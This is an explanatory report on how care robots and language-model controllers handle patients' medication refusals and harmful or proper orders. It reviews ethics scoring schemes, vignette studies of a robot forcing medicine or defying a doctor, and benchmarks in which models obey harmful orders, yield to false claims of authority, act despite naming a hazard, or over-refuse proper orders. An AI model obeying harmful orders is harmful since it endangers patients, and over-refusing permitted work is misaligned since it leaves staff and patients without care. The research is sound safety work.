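A nurse would usually begin by asking why. Mrs Hall might say the tablet gives her a tickly cough, a common side effect of ramipril, and the prescriber could switch her to a similar drug that rarely causes it. Other patients refuse because a tablet is hard to swallow, or because a diuretic would keep them near a toilet all morning. A robot would miss these reasons if it only repeated its reminder.

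The nurse also makes sure the patient knows what the medicine is for and what may happen without it. *Ethics 4.0* (Soares, Piçarra and colleagues, 2023) summarises the international code of ethics for nurses. Under the code, patients may refuse any treatment, and nurses should respect their choices, give them the information they need, and consider whether a cognitive or emotional impairment affects their capacity to decide.

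In England and Wales, adults lack capacity if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, retain it long enough to decide, weigh it, or communicate a choice. Mrs Hall might be unable to weigh up a heart operation but able to decide about a tablet, or a fever might confuse her at midnight but clear by morning. If she has capacity, her refusal stands. If she lacks it, staff must act in her best interests, which may mean offering the tablet again later. Hiding it in jam would require a formal decision, usually involving the prescriber, a pharmacist and her family.

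The nurse then records the refusal, the reason and what happened next. A blank on the chart is dangerous because the next nurse can't tell whether Mrs Hall took the tablet. How quickly the nurse must report a refusal depends on the drug. A refused vitamin can wait for the next review, but refused insulin or epilepsy medicine may need a call within the hour. Repeated refusals should reach the prescriber even when a single missed dose would do no harm.

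The law may allow doctors to treat a detained psychiatric patient's mental disorder against the patient's will, but in England and Wales that power would not cover an unrelated blood-pressure tablet. Holding a patient still to give the tablet would also be restraint.

### Giving duties numbers

A robot facing a refusal therefore has to choose whether to accept it, ask again or tell someone. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Hartford, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut, worked on this choice for more than a decade.

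The Andersons began with MedEthEx, a program that only gave advice. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes it as a tool for a health worker whose competent adult patient has rejected a recommended treatment. The worker can accept the decision or try again to change the patient's mind. The program uses the philosopher W. D. Ross's idea of a prima facie duty, an obligation that holds unless a stronger one overrides it. Ross left people to judge by intuition which duty was stronger. The Andersons thought this would let people rationalise whatever they felt like doing, so they wanted a procedure instead.

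MedEthEx scores each action on three duties. For avoiding harm, the scale runs from −2, for an action likely to cause severe harm that could have been prevented, to +2, for one likely to prevent severe harm. The scale for doing good is similar and concerns the patient's quality of life. For respecting autonomy there are only three scores:

- +2 for accepting a refusal that the health worker believes is fully autonomous
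- +1 for accepting one that the worker believes is not fully autonomous
- −1 for trying again to change the patient's mind

To make a fully autonomous decision, a patient must have sufficient understanding and be sufficiently free of external constraints, such as pressure from others, and internal ones, such as pain, the effects of medication or irrational fear. This standard is stricter than legal capacity. A man who refuses a drug because he can't afford it may have legal capacity, but Anderson and colleagues count a lack of money as an external constraint.

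In one of the Andersons' cases, a patient refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life, because his long-standing religious beliefs forbid medication. On their scales, accepting his refusal scores −2 for harm and +2 for autonomy. They judge that the health worker should accept the refusal.

EthEl (Ethical Eldercare Robot) was the Andersons' later design for a machine that would act on such judgements itself. The main decision changed from whether to keep persuading the patient to whether to notify an overseer. In *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, Anderson and Anderson give the example of a resident who refuses medication and would come to some harm without it. Not notifying the overseer scores −1 for avoiding harm and +1 for autonomy, while notifying scores +1 and −1. Subtracting the first pair from the second gives (2, −2), so notifying is two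 degrees better on harm and two degrees worse on autonomy. They consider preventing harm more important in this case, so the robot should notify the overseer.

### How agreed cases become a rule

One such verdict doesn't settle what a robot should do in other cases. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes software that builds a general rule from verdicts on which ethicists agree. The software starts with a rule that accepts every preference, then tightens it until the rule rejects all the wrong preferences and still accepts all the right ones.

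Their worked example is a car that may take control from its driver, but two medication cases can also illustrate the method. The first is the refusal just described. In the second, an invented case, a resident declines a harmless vitamin and the ethicist says the robot should leave her alone. For any two actions, ΔH is how much better the first avoids harm than the second, and ΔA is how much better it respects autonomy.

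1. In the first case, preferring to notify is the right answer, (2, −2), and preferring silence is the wrong one, (−2, 2). Requiring ΔH ≥ −1 rejects the wrong answer.
2. In the vitamin case, preferring silence is right, (0, 2), and preferring to notify is wrong, (0, −2). The current rule accepts both, because 0 is greater than −1.
3. Raising the requirement to ΔH ≥ 1 rejects both wrong answers, but also loses the right answer to the vitamin case. The software therefore adds an alternative that recovers it.

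The result is

ΔH ≥ 1, or (ΔH ≥ −1 and ΔA ≥ −1)

Roughly, the robot may intrude to prevent harm, and otherwise should respect the patient's wishes. The rule that the Andersons' software learned for medication has the same form, with ΔB added for doing good:

ΔH ≥ 1, or ΔB ≥ 3, or (ΔH ≥ −1 and ΔB ≥ −3 and ΔA ≥ −1)

Applied to some invented refusals, it gives these results:

| Refused medicine | ΔH | ΔB | ΔA | Result |
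|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Painkiller** that prevents severe pain | 2 | 0 | −2 | Notify |
| **Tablet** that greatly improves daily life | 0 | 4 | −2 | Notify |
| **Cream** that slightly eases dry skin | 0 | 2 | −2 | Don't notify |
| **Tablet** with a small risk if missed | 1 | 0 | −2 | Tie |

The last row is a tie because both preferences satisfy the rule when it is read literally. Notifying passes the first test, and with the actions swapped, the differences become (−1, 0, 2), which pass the third. The Andersons allow the robot to choose any of the equally ranked actions. That may be acceptable in a close case, but staff would probably want to know that the robot could choose either action.

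The software also exposes disagreements. If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, the ethicist must add a missing duty, use a finer scale or change a verdict. Two nurses who disagreed about Mrs Hall could use it to learn whether they differed over the likely harm or over how much her wishes should count. Anderson and Anderson add that machines should not make decisions about matters where ethicists genuinely disagree.

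### Reminding, warning and notifying

The Andersons installed a prototype in Nao, a small humanoid often used in studies with older people, and believe it was the first robot to choose its actions with an ethical principle. They also imagine a day in an assisted living facility. A resident who is busy talking tells the robot that he will take his medicine later. Little is at stake yet, so the robot accepts the delay. By the second reminder, a doctor has indicated that the resident will soon be in a lot of pain without the medicine. He ignores the robot. His wishes are the same, but because the expected harm is now greater, the robot explains why it can't accept another delay and then fetches a nurse.

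Slides from 2017 by Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, in *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, show the calculation for a robot with six possible actions and seven duties. It receives ten perceptions, such as "low battery", "medication reminder time", "refused medication" and "ignored warning", and from these it scores each action on each duty. In the example on the slides, every action scores 0 for minimising harm, avoiding non-interaction and preventing immobility. The scores for the other four duties differ:

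| Duty | Remind | Warn | Notify | Charge | Engage | Seek task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Honour commitments** | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| **Maintain readiness** | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| **Do good to the patient** | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| **Respect autonomy** | 0 | −1 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot chooses to remind. Charging, reminding and seeking a task all total −1, so adding up each action's scores would not have decided between them. Reminding is two degrees better than charging at honouring commitments and two degrees worse at maintaining readiness, so the principle ranks a promised reminder above a fuller battery. It also ranks the reminder above looking for someone else to help, even though looking scores two degrees better for doing good.

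The table seems to describe a moment when a reminder is due, before any refusal. The slides have no table for what follows a refusal, but the autonomy scores suggest what the robot would do. Warning the patient lowers the autonomy score by one degree, and notifying an overseer lowers it by two. If Mrs Hall refused a tablet that she could safely miss, the robot would have little reason to do either. Greater likely harm could justify a warning and eventually a call to the nurse.

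### Why the robot cannot choose force

None of the six actions forces the patient to do anything. The autonomy scale in MedEthEx omitted −2 because the dilemma never involved forcing treatment on the patient. In *Towards a Principle-Based Healthcare Agent*, Anderson and Anderson (2015) likewise excluded the maximum violation of autonomy because they would not force a patient to take a recommended treatment.

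Leaving force out of the robot's options is safer than giving force a heavy penalty. A large enough estimate of harm, which might be wrong, could outweigh a penalty, but the robot can't select an action it never considers. A humanoid would need the same limit on its movements. If its reminder includes holding a cup to Mrs Hall's lips, it must take the cup away when she turns her head.

In the 2017 slides, notifying an overseer scores −2 for autonomy, the score that MedEthEx reserved for force. The two systems use different scales, so the scores may not be comparable. Still, the robot's designers evidently regarded reporting a patient's refusal as a considerable intrusion.

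### Who sets the numbers

The ethical verdicts behind MedEthEx came from the work of the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, and from the project's own ethicist, whose views Anderson and colleagues say reflect a general consensus. The Andersons propose checking the later principles with an "Ethical Turing Test", which compares the machine's choices with an ethicist's answers to the same dilemmas. A machine could pass by agreeing with ethicists, even on dilemmas that patients might have answered differently.

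There is some evidence of agreement outside philosophy. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (Zhong and Schmiedel, 2025) describes a study by Kim and colleagues in which caregivers and medical staff reached similar decisions about an older person who didn't take medicine despite a robot's reminders. They differed more over whether a robot should film someone in the bathroom to detect falls.

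Medical estimates matter at least as much as the ethics. If a doctor enters 0 for the harm of missing ramipril, the robot will not report Mrs Hall's refusal. That is reasonable for one tablet but not for two weeks of refusals. Unless the harm score rises with each missed dose or someone updates it, the robot will still not report her refusals, because it will be applying a sensible principle to an outdated score.

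Misunderstanding a patient causes similar problems. "Later", "What?" and "I've already had it" all differ from a refusal, but a robot with poor hearing may confuse them. If it records "I've already had it" as a refusal of a heart tablet, a nurse gets an unnecessary call. If it takes those words as proof that the patient swallowed the tablet, nobody may find out about a missed dose.

None of the ten perceptions in the slides concerns the patient's capacity to decide. The robot would therefore treat a lifelong religious objection and a refusal caused by delirium the same way, although MedEthEx gave different scores to accepting each one. When the likely harm is high, the robot calls a nurse, who can tell the two apart. The more worrying case is when a resident suddenly and angrily refuses a harmless vitamin she has happily taken for years. This change may be the first sign of an infection,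 but nothing would prompt the robot to report it.

### Whether applying a principle is deciding

One can argue that the Andersons' robot decides nothing, because ethicists supplied the verdicts, doctors supplied the estimates, and the software only compared numbers. The Andersons hold the designers responsible for what the robot does, although they call a robot with ethical principles an ethical agent.

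But no person chooses between reminding and notifying at the time, and the rule extends to cases that no ethicist has judged. MedEthEx could represent 18 cases, and it learned its principle from four of them and applied it to the other 14. The New Hampshire rule for missed medicines left less to the software, because its designers had specified that it should send an alert after a few failed reminders. In the Andersons' system, people specify what matters, and the software works out what to do for the patient in front of it. On this report's definition, the robot decides whether to start an action and whom to tell.

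The robot's decisions are unusually easy to inspect, though. If each of the ten perceptions is either true or false, there are at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and someone could print the robot's choice for each one for a nurse to review. The robot can also explain a choice by citing the part of the rule that produced it and the cases behind that part. After such a review, its behaviour would be close to a set of instructions people had approved in advance, provided that the scores depended only on those ten perceptions.

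### Refusing medicine at home

In *Robot carers, ethics, and older people*, Sorell and Draper (2014) would give the robot less freedom to tell anyone. They developed their framework for Care-O-bot, a robot companion for frail older people who have mental capacity and live at home. They argue that such people should be as free as younger adults to take risks and make mistakes.

They suggest that a sensor that detects missed tablets could alert the user instead of a remote carer, so that the user can decide whether to take them. A robot should not normally report on its user without permission. Autonomy should usually come before safety, even if the person suffers a minor injury or one they can tolerate and survive. Someone who would rather risk a week of bruises than use a walking frame should be able to switch off the robot's prompts.

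Sorell and Draper allow exceptions. They accept that a robot may sometimes have to report a fall against the person's wishes, and that it should not obey a request to drop its user from a balcony, because it can't normally tell whether the user is competent to make that request. With medicines, it is difficult to tell tolerable harm from major harm, because a missed blood-pressure tablet causes no visible harm and the first visible effect of missing many could be a stroke.

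The Andersons' robot assists staff who are already responsible for the residents' medicines, so a nurse would expect to hear about refusals. In Mrs Hall's own home, a private reminder may be enough if she has agreed in advance which missed medicines justify a call to someone else. If she develops dementia, she is no longer in the group Sorell and Draper had in mind, and the agreement needs to be reviewed.

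### A nurse, a robot and an order to use force

The Andersons consulted ethicists. In *Moral psychology of nursing robots* (2023), Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues asked care-home residents and the public about a robot that, unlike the Andersons', can use force.

Their story takes place in 2035. A patient in involuntary treatment refuses medicine, and the chief physician has told Lena that the patient must take it. Lena is either an experienced nurse or an advanced nursing robot. She knows, from experience or from the robot's database, that the medicine is not absolutely necessary. In one ending Lena forces the patient to take it, and in the other she defies the doctor and does not give it.

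An anthropologist first interviewed 30 residents, aged 69 to 97, of nine Finnish care homes, who heard the version in which a robot uses force. Most reacted with aversion, fear or unease. Many were so troubled by the patient's loss of autonomy that they forgot a robot was involved. When asked to imagine a human nurse instead, some thought that would be worse because a person would knowingly violate the patient's wishes. Many others said a nurse could at least explain the order or ask the doctor about it. Two thirds held the doctor or the programmer responsible, and residents were adamant that the robot was not.

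Each participant in the four experiments read one version and rated Lena's conduct on ten statements, such as whether it was morally right, necessary or inhumane. The average of the ten ratings was the approval score, from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | People analysed | What varied besides Lena and the ending | How much less people approved of force by the robot than by the nurse | Variation explained by the choice to force (partial η²) |
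|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First test** | 135 | Nothing | 0.97 points | 0.07 |
| **Competence** | 981 | Lena is competent or makes constant mistakes | 0.58 if competent, 0.68 if not | 0.03 |
| **Outcome** | 267 | The patient lives or dies the next day | 0.56 if the patient lives, 0.70 if not | 0.10 |
| **Chain of command** | 500 | The doctor is a person or an AI | Probably about 0.7 | 0.17 |

Partial η² is the share of the variation in scores that a factor explains after the other factors in the analysis are set aside. By the usual rules of thumb, 0.01 is small, 0.06 is medium and 0.14 is large.

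The paper gives a difference of 1.44 points for the last experiment. With 500 people and the published test statistic, a gap that large would mean answers were about twice as spread out as in the other experiments. The figure is probably the sum of the gaps for the human doctor and the AI doctor. The abstract gives a total of 2,150 people for the experiments, but the listed samples add up to 2,103 recruits, of whom 1,883 remained in the analyses.

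In every experiment, people disapproved more of forced medication when a robot did it than when a nurse did, but they generally judged the two about equally for respecting the refusal. The gap remained when the story praised the robot's work, which makes it less likely that people condemned the robot merely because they assumed it was incompetent. The gap also didn't depend on the patient's death, although participants rated any decision more harshly if the patient died, and it persisted when an AI replaced the human doctor.

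In the competence experiment, people made an exception for an error-prone human nurse. They preferred her to obey the doctor, by 0.35 points, perhaps because they trusted the doctor's judgement more than hers. They made no such exception for an error-prone robot. In the chain-of-command experiment, the most popular form of disobedience was a robot defying an AI doctor.

### Insisting without force

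Soares and colleagues adapted the story for 524 people, most of them Brazilian or Portuguese. Their patient, Mrs M., lives at home, has no cognitive impairment and refuses a medicine because it is unpleasant. Lena, again a nurse or a robot, explains either the benefits of taking it or the harm of not taking it. Lena then either accepts the refusal or, without touching Mrs M., tells her that she will have to take the medicine.

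| Average rating, 1–7 | Accepted the refusal | Overrode it |
|---|---|---|
| **Moral acceptance** | 5.16 | 4.54 |
| **Warmth** | 4.88 | 3.39 |
| **Competence** | 4.83 | 5.14 |
| **Trustworthiness** | 5.11 | 5.37 |

People thought that accepting the refusal was morally better and much warmer, yet they rated Lena as more competent and trustworthy when Lena overrode it. The differences in competence and trustworthiness were small, with a partial η² of 0.016 and 0.013, compared with 0.246 for warmth, and the advantage in trustworthiness appeared only when Lena had described the benefits of the medicine. Even so, a company that adjusted its robot to earn the highest ratings for competence and trust might end up with one that overrides patients' refusals.

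Unlike the Finnish team, Soares and colleagues found no significant difference in moral acceptance between the nurse and the robot, possibly because their robot only spoke. People may tolerate a pushy robot about as well as a pushy nurse but object more to being physically overpowered by a machine than by a nurse. The studies also differed in country, patient, setting and questionnaire, so this is only a guess. An experiment that varied only the use of force could test it.

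### The limits of stories

Laakasuo and colleagues defend their use of vignettes (short stories) by pointing out that the main result held online and in person and in two cultures. That is good evidence that the result is not a fluke, but it can't show how people would react to a real robot beside the bed, or whether they would feel differently about one that had brought their tea every morning for a year. In the Portuguese study, 84% of participants found the situation realistic, but fewer than one in eight had ever needed care at home.

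The wording may also have widened the gap between the robot and the human nurse in the Finnish results. In the story, the nurse "decides" what to do, while the robot "calculates" that one course is better. Calculating sounds colder, especially just before someone uses force. But the robot also "calculates" when it respects the refusal, and it received no general penalty in that case, so the wording can't be the whole explanation.

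A larger problem is that both stories leave out most of what a nurse would do. Nobody assesses the patient's capacity, and the Finnish Lena doesn't ask the patient for a reason or call the doctor to point out that the medicine isn't essential. She can only obey the order or defy it. One of the Finnish residents, aged 73, said that a human nurse could check with the doctor what the order meant. The experiments therefore measure how people judge two extremes, while the Andersons' robot works mainly between them.

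### What people in a care home want

Zhong and Schmiedel asked about a more ordinary refusal. They interviewed 23 people at a care home (residents, caregivers, therapists, relatives and bystanders) about a robot that would remind residents of therapy sessions and walk them there. Every group agreed that the resident's choice should come before the therapy, but everyone except the residents wanted the robot to try some persuasion first. "It should motivate but not decide," one relative said. A therapist said that staff always try at least twice, but doubted that a robot could recognise when another two sentences might help and when there was no chance.

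Opinions changed when a refusal could lead to an accident. Some residents, for example, wanted to walk back from therapy alone. One caregiver objected that certain residents can't judge the danger and might fall where nobody could find them. "In this case, safety comes first", the caregiver concluded. Participants in international focus groups that tested Sorell and Draper's framework likewise put autonomy first except where safety was at risk.

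Therapists also wanted the robot to tell them when someone refused. This would let them find out why, but a resident who had told the robot in confidence that therapy hurt might feel betrayed. The interviews were about therapy, where missing one session is seldom an emergency. The same people might want the robot to report sooner and persist longer if a resident refused insulin.

### A robot that can disobey

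Laakasuo and colleagues found that people preferred a robot that disobeyed the doctor to one that obeyed. Of their results, this one matters most for the distinction between tool and actor, because it suggests that people want a care robot to be able to refuse an order, at least an order to force inessential medicine on an unwilling patient. A plain tool such as a hoist can't refuse, and goes up when the carer presses the button even if the patient is shouting to be let down.

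The experiments don't fully establish the point. Nobody asked participants to choose between an obedient robot and one that could disobey, and Laakasuo and colleagues acknowledge that an explicit choice might give a different answer. Participants may have been glad just that the patient escaped forced medication. A dispenser with no arms would also have spared the patient, without disobeying anyone, and so would a humanoid whose designers had ruled out force, as the Andersons did.

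A fixed limit works well for orders that a robot should never carry out. Other orders, such as giving Mrs Hall her ramipril at eight, are right on most days and wrong on some. To refuse only on the wrong days, the robot would have to judge the situation itself, and it might refuse a good order because its database was out of date. The risk is smaller if the robot disobeys only by putting the cup down and fetching a nurse, who can find out what is wrong and still give the tablet a few minutes later.

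## Language models as the robot's decision-maker: a test of 72 models

A robot that must judge each morning whether to hand over the cup or put it down needs software that can interpret situations its designers didn't foresee. Many developers now propose using a large language model, the kind of program that runs chatbots such as ChatGPT. It has learned from vast amounts of text to produce a fitting reply to the text it receives. A nurse can give it an order in her own words, and it can choose the robot's next action or refuse.

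### From a sentence to a movement

A language model produces text, so other software must turn that text into movement. *Framework for Integrating Large Language Models with a Robotic Health Attendant* (Kim, Windle and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated robot at the University of Nebraska that works this way. Before the robot starts, ChatGPT receives a description of the room with the coordinates of the patient, the bed and a cup of water. It also receives a list of the robot's skills, such as driving to a place or picking something up, written steps for common tasks, and rules for formatting its replies.

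When a user typed a request to bring the patient some water, ChatGPT returned a short structured command that named one skill and the coordinates of the cup. The robot's ordinary navigation software then planned the route and drove the robot there. When the robot reported that it had finished, ChatGPT returned the next command. The task took four commands, which were to drive to the cup, pick it up, drive to a spot near the patient and let go. Each reply took about two seconds, which the researchers consider too slow for a robot working close to people.

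The language model therefore works one level above a learned lifting policy like AIREC's. If a robot had both, the model would choose whom to lift and when to begin, and the policy would move the arms.

The main attraction of using a language model is that people can speak normally. *Multimodal-Language-Model-Driven Interaction and Companionship for Service Robots in Elderly-Care Facilities* (2026) reports that a robot with a language model succeeded in 84 of 90 spoken trials, while a keyword-based system succeeded in 44. The keyword system failed every time with indirect requests such as "I'm thirsty", which the language model correctly treated as a request for a drink. But if Mrs Hall says she is thirsty an hour before an operation, a nurse will know that she mustn't drink. The model can take the operation into account only if somebody has included it in the text the model receives.

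Most of the evidence so far concerns conversation. *Exploration of Foundation Model-Based Robots in Patient and Elderly Care* (2026), a review, concludes that in the near term these robots will be more useful for supporting communication than for making diagnoses or treatment decisions by themselves.

### A test with 270 harmful orders

Kim and his colleagues studied whether the robot would follow orders. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) adapted the Nebraska design to test whether it would refuse when it should. They tested 72 language models on 270 harmful orders.

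The orders fall into nine categories, with 30 in each: delaying an emergency response, manipulating medical devices, physical abuse, wrong treatment, breaches of privacy, discrimination between patients, obstructing staff, stealing supplies and damaging the hospital. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote most of them but refused three categories, so the researchers used a smaller version, GPT-4.1 mini, to write those. A newer model, GPT-5, then confirmed that every order breached at least one of the American Medical Association's nine principles of medical ethics.

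The patient room existed only as text and held three patients, a nurse, a visitor and equipment, including a life-support machine. The robot had 11 skills. Four moved the robot or an object, five summarised or altered information, one switched machines on and off, and the last was to do nothing. Each model received a single order in a fresh session and replied with a command or a refusal. A stand-in program confirmed each command as if a robot had carried it out, so the model could continue.

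GPT-5.4 then scored each exchange against the same ethical principles. A model's violation rate is the share of its responses to the harmful orders that breached at least one principle. The researchers checked 45 responses by hand and found the automated scores consistent with their own judgement.

### Which models obeyed

The average violation rate was 54.4%, or about 147 of the 270 orders. The safest model had a rate of 6.3% (17 orders) and the least safe 98.1% (265 orders). Thirty-seven of the 72 models had rates above 50%.

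| Model family | Average violation rate | Equivalent number of orders out of 270 |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude** (Anthropic) | 13.5% | 36 |
| **Gemini** (Google) | 28.0% | 76 |
| **GPT** (OpenAI) | 36.9% | 100 |
| **Qwen** (Alibaba) | 63.4% | 171 |
| **Gemma** (Google) | 64.4% | 174 |
| **Llama** (Meta) | 80.7% | 218 |

The first three families are proprietary, meaning the developer keeps the model on its own servers and sells access. The other three are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. The median violation rate was 23.7% for proprietary models and 72.8% for open-weight ones. Google makes both Gemini and Gemma, so the difference can't be explained only by how much each company cares about safety.

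Age and size explain much of the variation among open-weight models. Nakao and Takemoto's statistical model predicts the violation rate as

0.692 − 0.105 × S − 0.130 × D

where S is how far a model's size lies above the average and D is how far its release date does, both in standard deviations and with size on a logarithmic scale. An average open-weight model would have a violation rate of 69%. One that was a standard deviation larger and a standard deviation newer would have a rate of about 46%, which is a large improvement but still far too high for a ward. Newer proprietary models also tended to be safer. The oldest GPT model in the test, GPT-3.5 Turbo, had a rate of 93.3%.

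Rules on patient data often make it hard for hospitals to send information to an outside company, so a hospital may prefer a model that runs on its own computers. Nakao and Takemoto point out that these are the open-weight models, which did worst in the test.

Medical training did not reliably make models safer in this test. The researchers compared 14 medical models with the general models developers had built them from. Seven of the 14 had lower violation rates than their originals, and the average difference of 3.4 percentage points was not statistically significant. Medical training mostly teaches a model to answer clinical questions well, and learning to be more helpful can make it less likely to refuse.

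A written reminder didn't help much either. For the 17 models with violation rates above 80%, the researchers added sentences before and after each order telling the model to be responsible and avoid harmful content. Their average rate fell from 90.1% to 84.6%. With the same reminder, one small medical model, a version of MedGemma, refused 96.3% of proper orders, up from 7.0%.

### Why plausible orders are harder to refuse

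In most model families, violation rates were higher for orders to delay an emergency response or manipulate a device than for orders to steal supplies or damage the hospital. Nakao and Takemoto suggest that the harm in theft or destruction is obvious from the wording, whereas an order about an alarm or a machine can look like ordinary clinical work.

On a ward, an order that sounds harmful is often ordinary clinical work. A nurse who has just checked a patient may rightly tell a robot to ignore an alarm that is still sounding, but a visitor who wants some quiet may use the same words. One of the published orders is to change a life-support setting immediately, without any indication of who is speaking. That would be reckless from a stranger but might be correct from an intensive-care doctor. Some of the violations therefore show that models carry out orders without establishing who gave them,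 which is a different fault from failing to recognise an obviously cruel order.

Orders to ignore something raise another difficulty, because a robot can obey them by standing still. If the model refuses in words but issues no command, the patient gets no more help than if the model had obeyed. The 11 skills include no way to page anyone, so the robot would have had to drive to the nurse to get help.

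In an earlier study, *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) found the same weakness with an even more ordinary task. They asked four chatbots available in December 2023 to rate whether various robot tasks were acceptable, including harmful ones such as theft, blackmail and spying. The only harmful task that all four rated acceptable was moving a disabled person's mobility aid out of reach without permission. It was also the only one that Microsoft's Copilot, the most cautious of the four, rated acceptable.

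A patient who can't reach her walking frame may be stuck in her chair, or may get up without it and fall. Azeem and colleagues quote a saying among wheelchair users that breaking a wheelchair is like breaking their legs. The task is easy to mistake for tidying up because care staff move frames and wheelchairs all day to clear a path or make a bed. A robot that had to move a frame could ask first and put it back within reach, without needing to suspect anybody.

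The wording of a task also mattered. All four chatbots rejected sexual predation when the task named it, but two accepted a description of covert filming that amounted to it. The study used old models, ran each prompt once and involved no robot, so its results are a poor guide to the models of late 2026. But Nakao and Takemoto also found that much newer models accept harmful orders more readily when the orders sound like chores.

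### When the robot refuses a proper order

A robot that refused every order would have a violation rate of zero. To detect this, Nakao and Takemoto had GPT-5.4 rewrite each harmful order as a proper one of similar length that the robot could carry out with its 11 skills. The over-refusal rate is the share of these proper orders that a model explicitly refused.

The average was 11.9%, and 44 of the 72 models were below 10%. Some of the more cautious models refused far more, including Claude Opus 4.6 (33.5%), Gemini 2.5 Pro (34.4%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (46.3%). The figures exclude milder obstruction, such as asking for unnecessary confirmation or doing only part of a task, so they probably understate how much obstruction staff would experience.

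Across all 72 models, there was no significant link between obeying harmful orders and refusing proper ones, but there was one within the most cautious families. Among the seven Claude models, those that obeyed fewer harmful orders generally refused more proper ones (a rank correlation of −0.89), and the seven Gemini models showed a similar pattern (−0.82). Better models can improve on both measures, but making an already careful model more careful may also make it less useful.

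Both errors can hurt patients.

| Order about | If the robot obeys when it should refuse | If the robot refuses when it should obey |
|---|---|---|
| **An alarm** | A patient gets worse while the robot waits | A nurse leaves another patient to deal with a false alarm |
| **A device** | Equipment that a patient depends on stops | A monitor that nobody needs beeps all night |
| **Medicine** | A patient gets tablets meant for someone else | A patient in pain waits for a prescribed painkiller |
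| **Records** | A visitor reads a patient's diagnosis | A nurse starts a shift without a summary of the notes |

Azeem and colleagues treat a wrongful refusal as undesirable but safe, because a robot that does nothing can't do anything forbidden. This makes sense for a robot that makes coffee, but not for one that brings medicines that must be taken on time, such as tablets for Parkinson's disease.

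How often each error occurs depends on how often people give each kind of order. Suppose that staff and patients give a ward's robot 200 proper orders a day, and that someone gives it a harmful order once a week, usually by mistake. The robot would refuse about 24 proper orders a day at the average over-refusal rate, and 67 at the rate for Claude Opus 4.6. It would carry out about 12 harmful orders a year at the median violation rate for proprietary models, and 38 at the median for open-weight models.

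The number of wrongful refusals in real use would probably be lower. The proper orders in the test were rewritten from harmful ones, so many concern medicines, machines or private records, and few robots would refuse to fetch a blanket. Even so, nurses who were refused dozens of times a day would soon stop using the robot or learn which phrases made it comply, and a visitor could learn the same phrases.

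### Newer models and physical robots

Nakao and Takemoto tested models released up to April 2026, several generations behind the best ones at the end of the year. They also switched off extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before answering, wherever the developer allowed it. A model that reasoned first might have noticed more of the harmful orders. OpenAI's models wrote most of the test and judged all of it, so they may share blind spots that affected the scores. The test also presented each order on its own, so it didn't measure how models respond when a user argues.

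*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six newer models with reasoning on a low setting. The orders were innocent, but something in the scene made them dangerous. In one, somebody asks the robot to clear away a knife, and the only free surface is a child's toy box. Alt gave the models the same information in six ways, from a chat question about an imaginary robot to step-by-step control of a simulated arm. The share of dangerous tasks that ended in an unsafe action rose from 14% in chat to 47% in the simulator. The models put the knife in the toy box in 4 of 240 trials when they had to give a single answer, and in 69 of 120 when they controlled the robot one step at a time.

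The three open-weight models accounted for the whole increase. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the three, rose from 2% in chat to 80% in the simulator. The proprietary models showed no measurable increase. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol stayed at or below 10% throughout, and Claude Fable 5.2 ranged from 11% to 31%. The safest models again showed signs of overcaution. In 73% of the unsafe trials, the model had pointed out the hazard before going ahead, as if a ward robot said that a patient mustn't drink before her operation and then gave her a drink.

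A test on a physical robot gives less reason for confidence in proprietary models. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) gave six of them control of a two-armed robot. One of the five tasks was openly violent, though only towards a doll, and the others looked mundane but could cause a fire, an explosion or poisonous fumes. The models refused 72% of these requests in text, but when they controlled the robot's grippers they refused in 18% of 612 trials. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request in text but none when it controlled the robot.

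The transcripts show several reasons for this. Sometimes the model misidentified an object. Sometimes it named the object correctly but didn't predict what would happen to it, even though the same model cited the danger when asked in text. In a few trials, it identified the doll as a doll and went ahead anyway. Only 12 of the 214 refusals came partway through a task, and Sun and colleagues infer that models check for harm at the start and rarely again. When a robot lifts a patient, the most important warning signs, such as a cry of pain or a face turning grey, may appear only once the patient is in the air.

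It isn't clear why the proprietary models did so much worse here than in Alt's test. Alt always gave the model a cue that revealed the hazard, while Sun and colleagues often left it to recognise the danger from the objects. But in their simulation, refusals stayed at 18% even when the models received a list of the objects, so failure to identify the objects can't fully explain the result. The two studies also used different tasks and controls. Neither involved a patient, and nobody has repeated the 270 care orders on a physical robot.

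Hospitals should test the complete robot with the same model, controls and reasoning settings that it will use on the ward. GPT-5.6 Sol would have earned full marks in a certification test based on chat alone. King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* reports the mobility-aid researchers' call for independent safety certification similar to that in aviation or medicine.

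### Who may give a care robot orders

In the first Nebraska simulation, the user typed "I am Nurse Kim in charge of patient care here", and nothing checked whether this was true. The robot later drove to a set of coordinates in response to an order that included no name.

A newer version from Nebraska, *LLM-Orchestrated Framework for Multifunctional Robotic Health Attendant (RHA) in Healthcare Environments* (2026), requires users to log in to an account with a role and an access level. When a user types an order, a language model matches it to a task on an approved list, compares the user's access level with the level the task requires, and returns "True" or "False" for permission.

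Giving the last step to a language model is odd, because one line of ordinary code can compare two numbers, and persuasion cannot change its result. The paper recommends fixed limits for later versions, including rules that match patients to medicines and restrict access. It also recommends that a user approve a readable summary of the plan before the robot acts. The system runs only in simulation, and the researchers do not intend it for clinical use yet.

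Fixed limits matter because models can give in under pressure. In Alt's test, when a model declined a dangerous task, a scripted operator first offered reassurance, then claimed to be in charge, and finally complained about the consequences of refusing. None of this added information about the hazard. Models controlling a robot gave in about twice as often as they did in chat. Anyone can claim to be in charge, so a robot should judge a person's authority only by their login.

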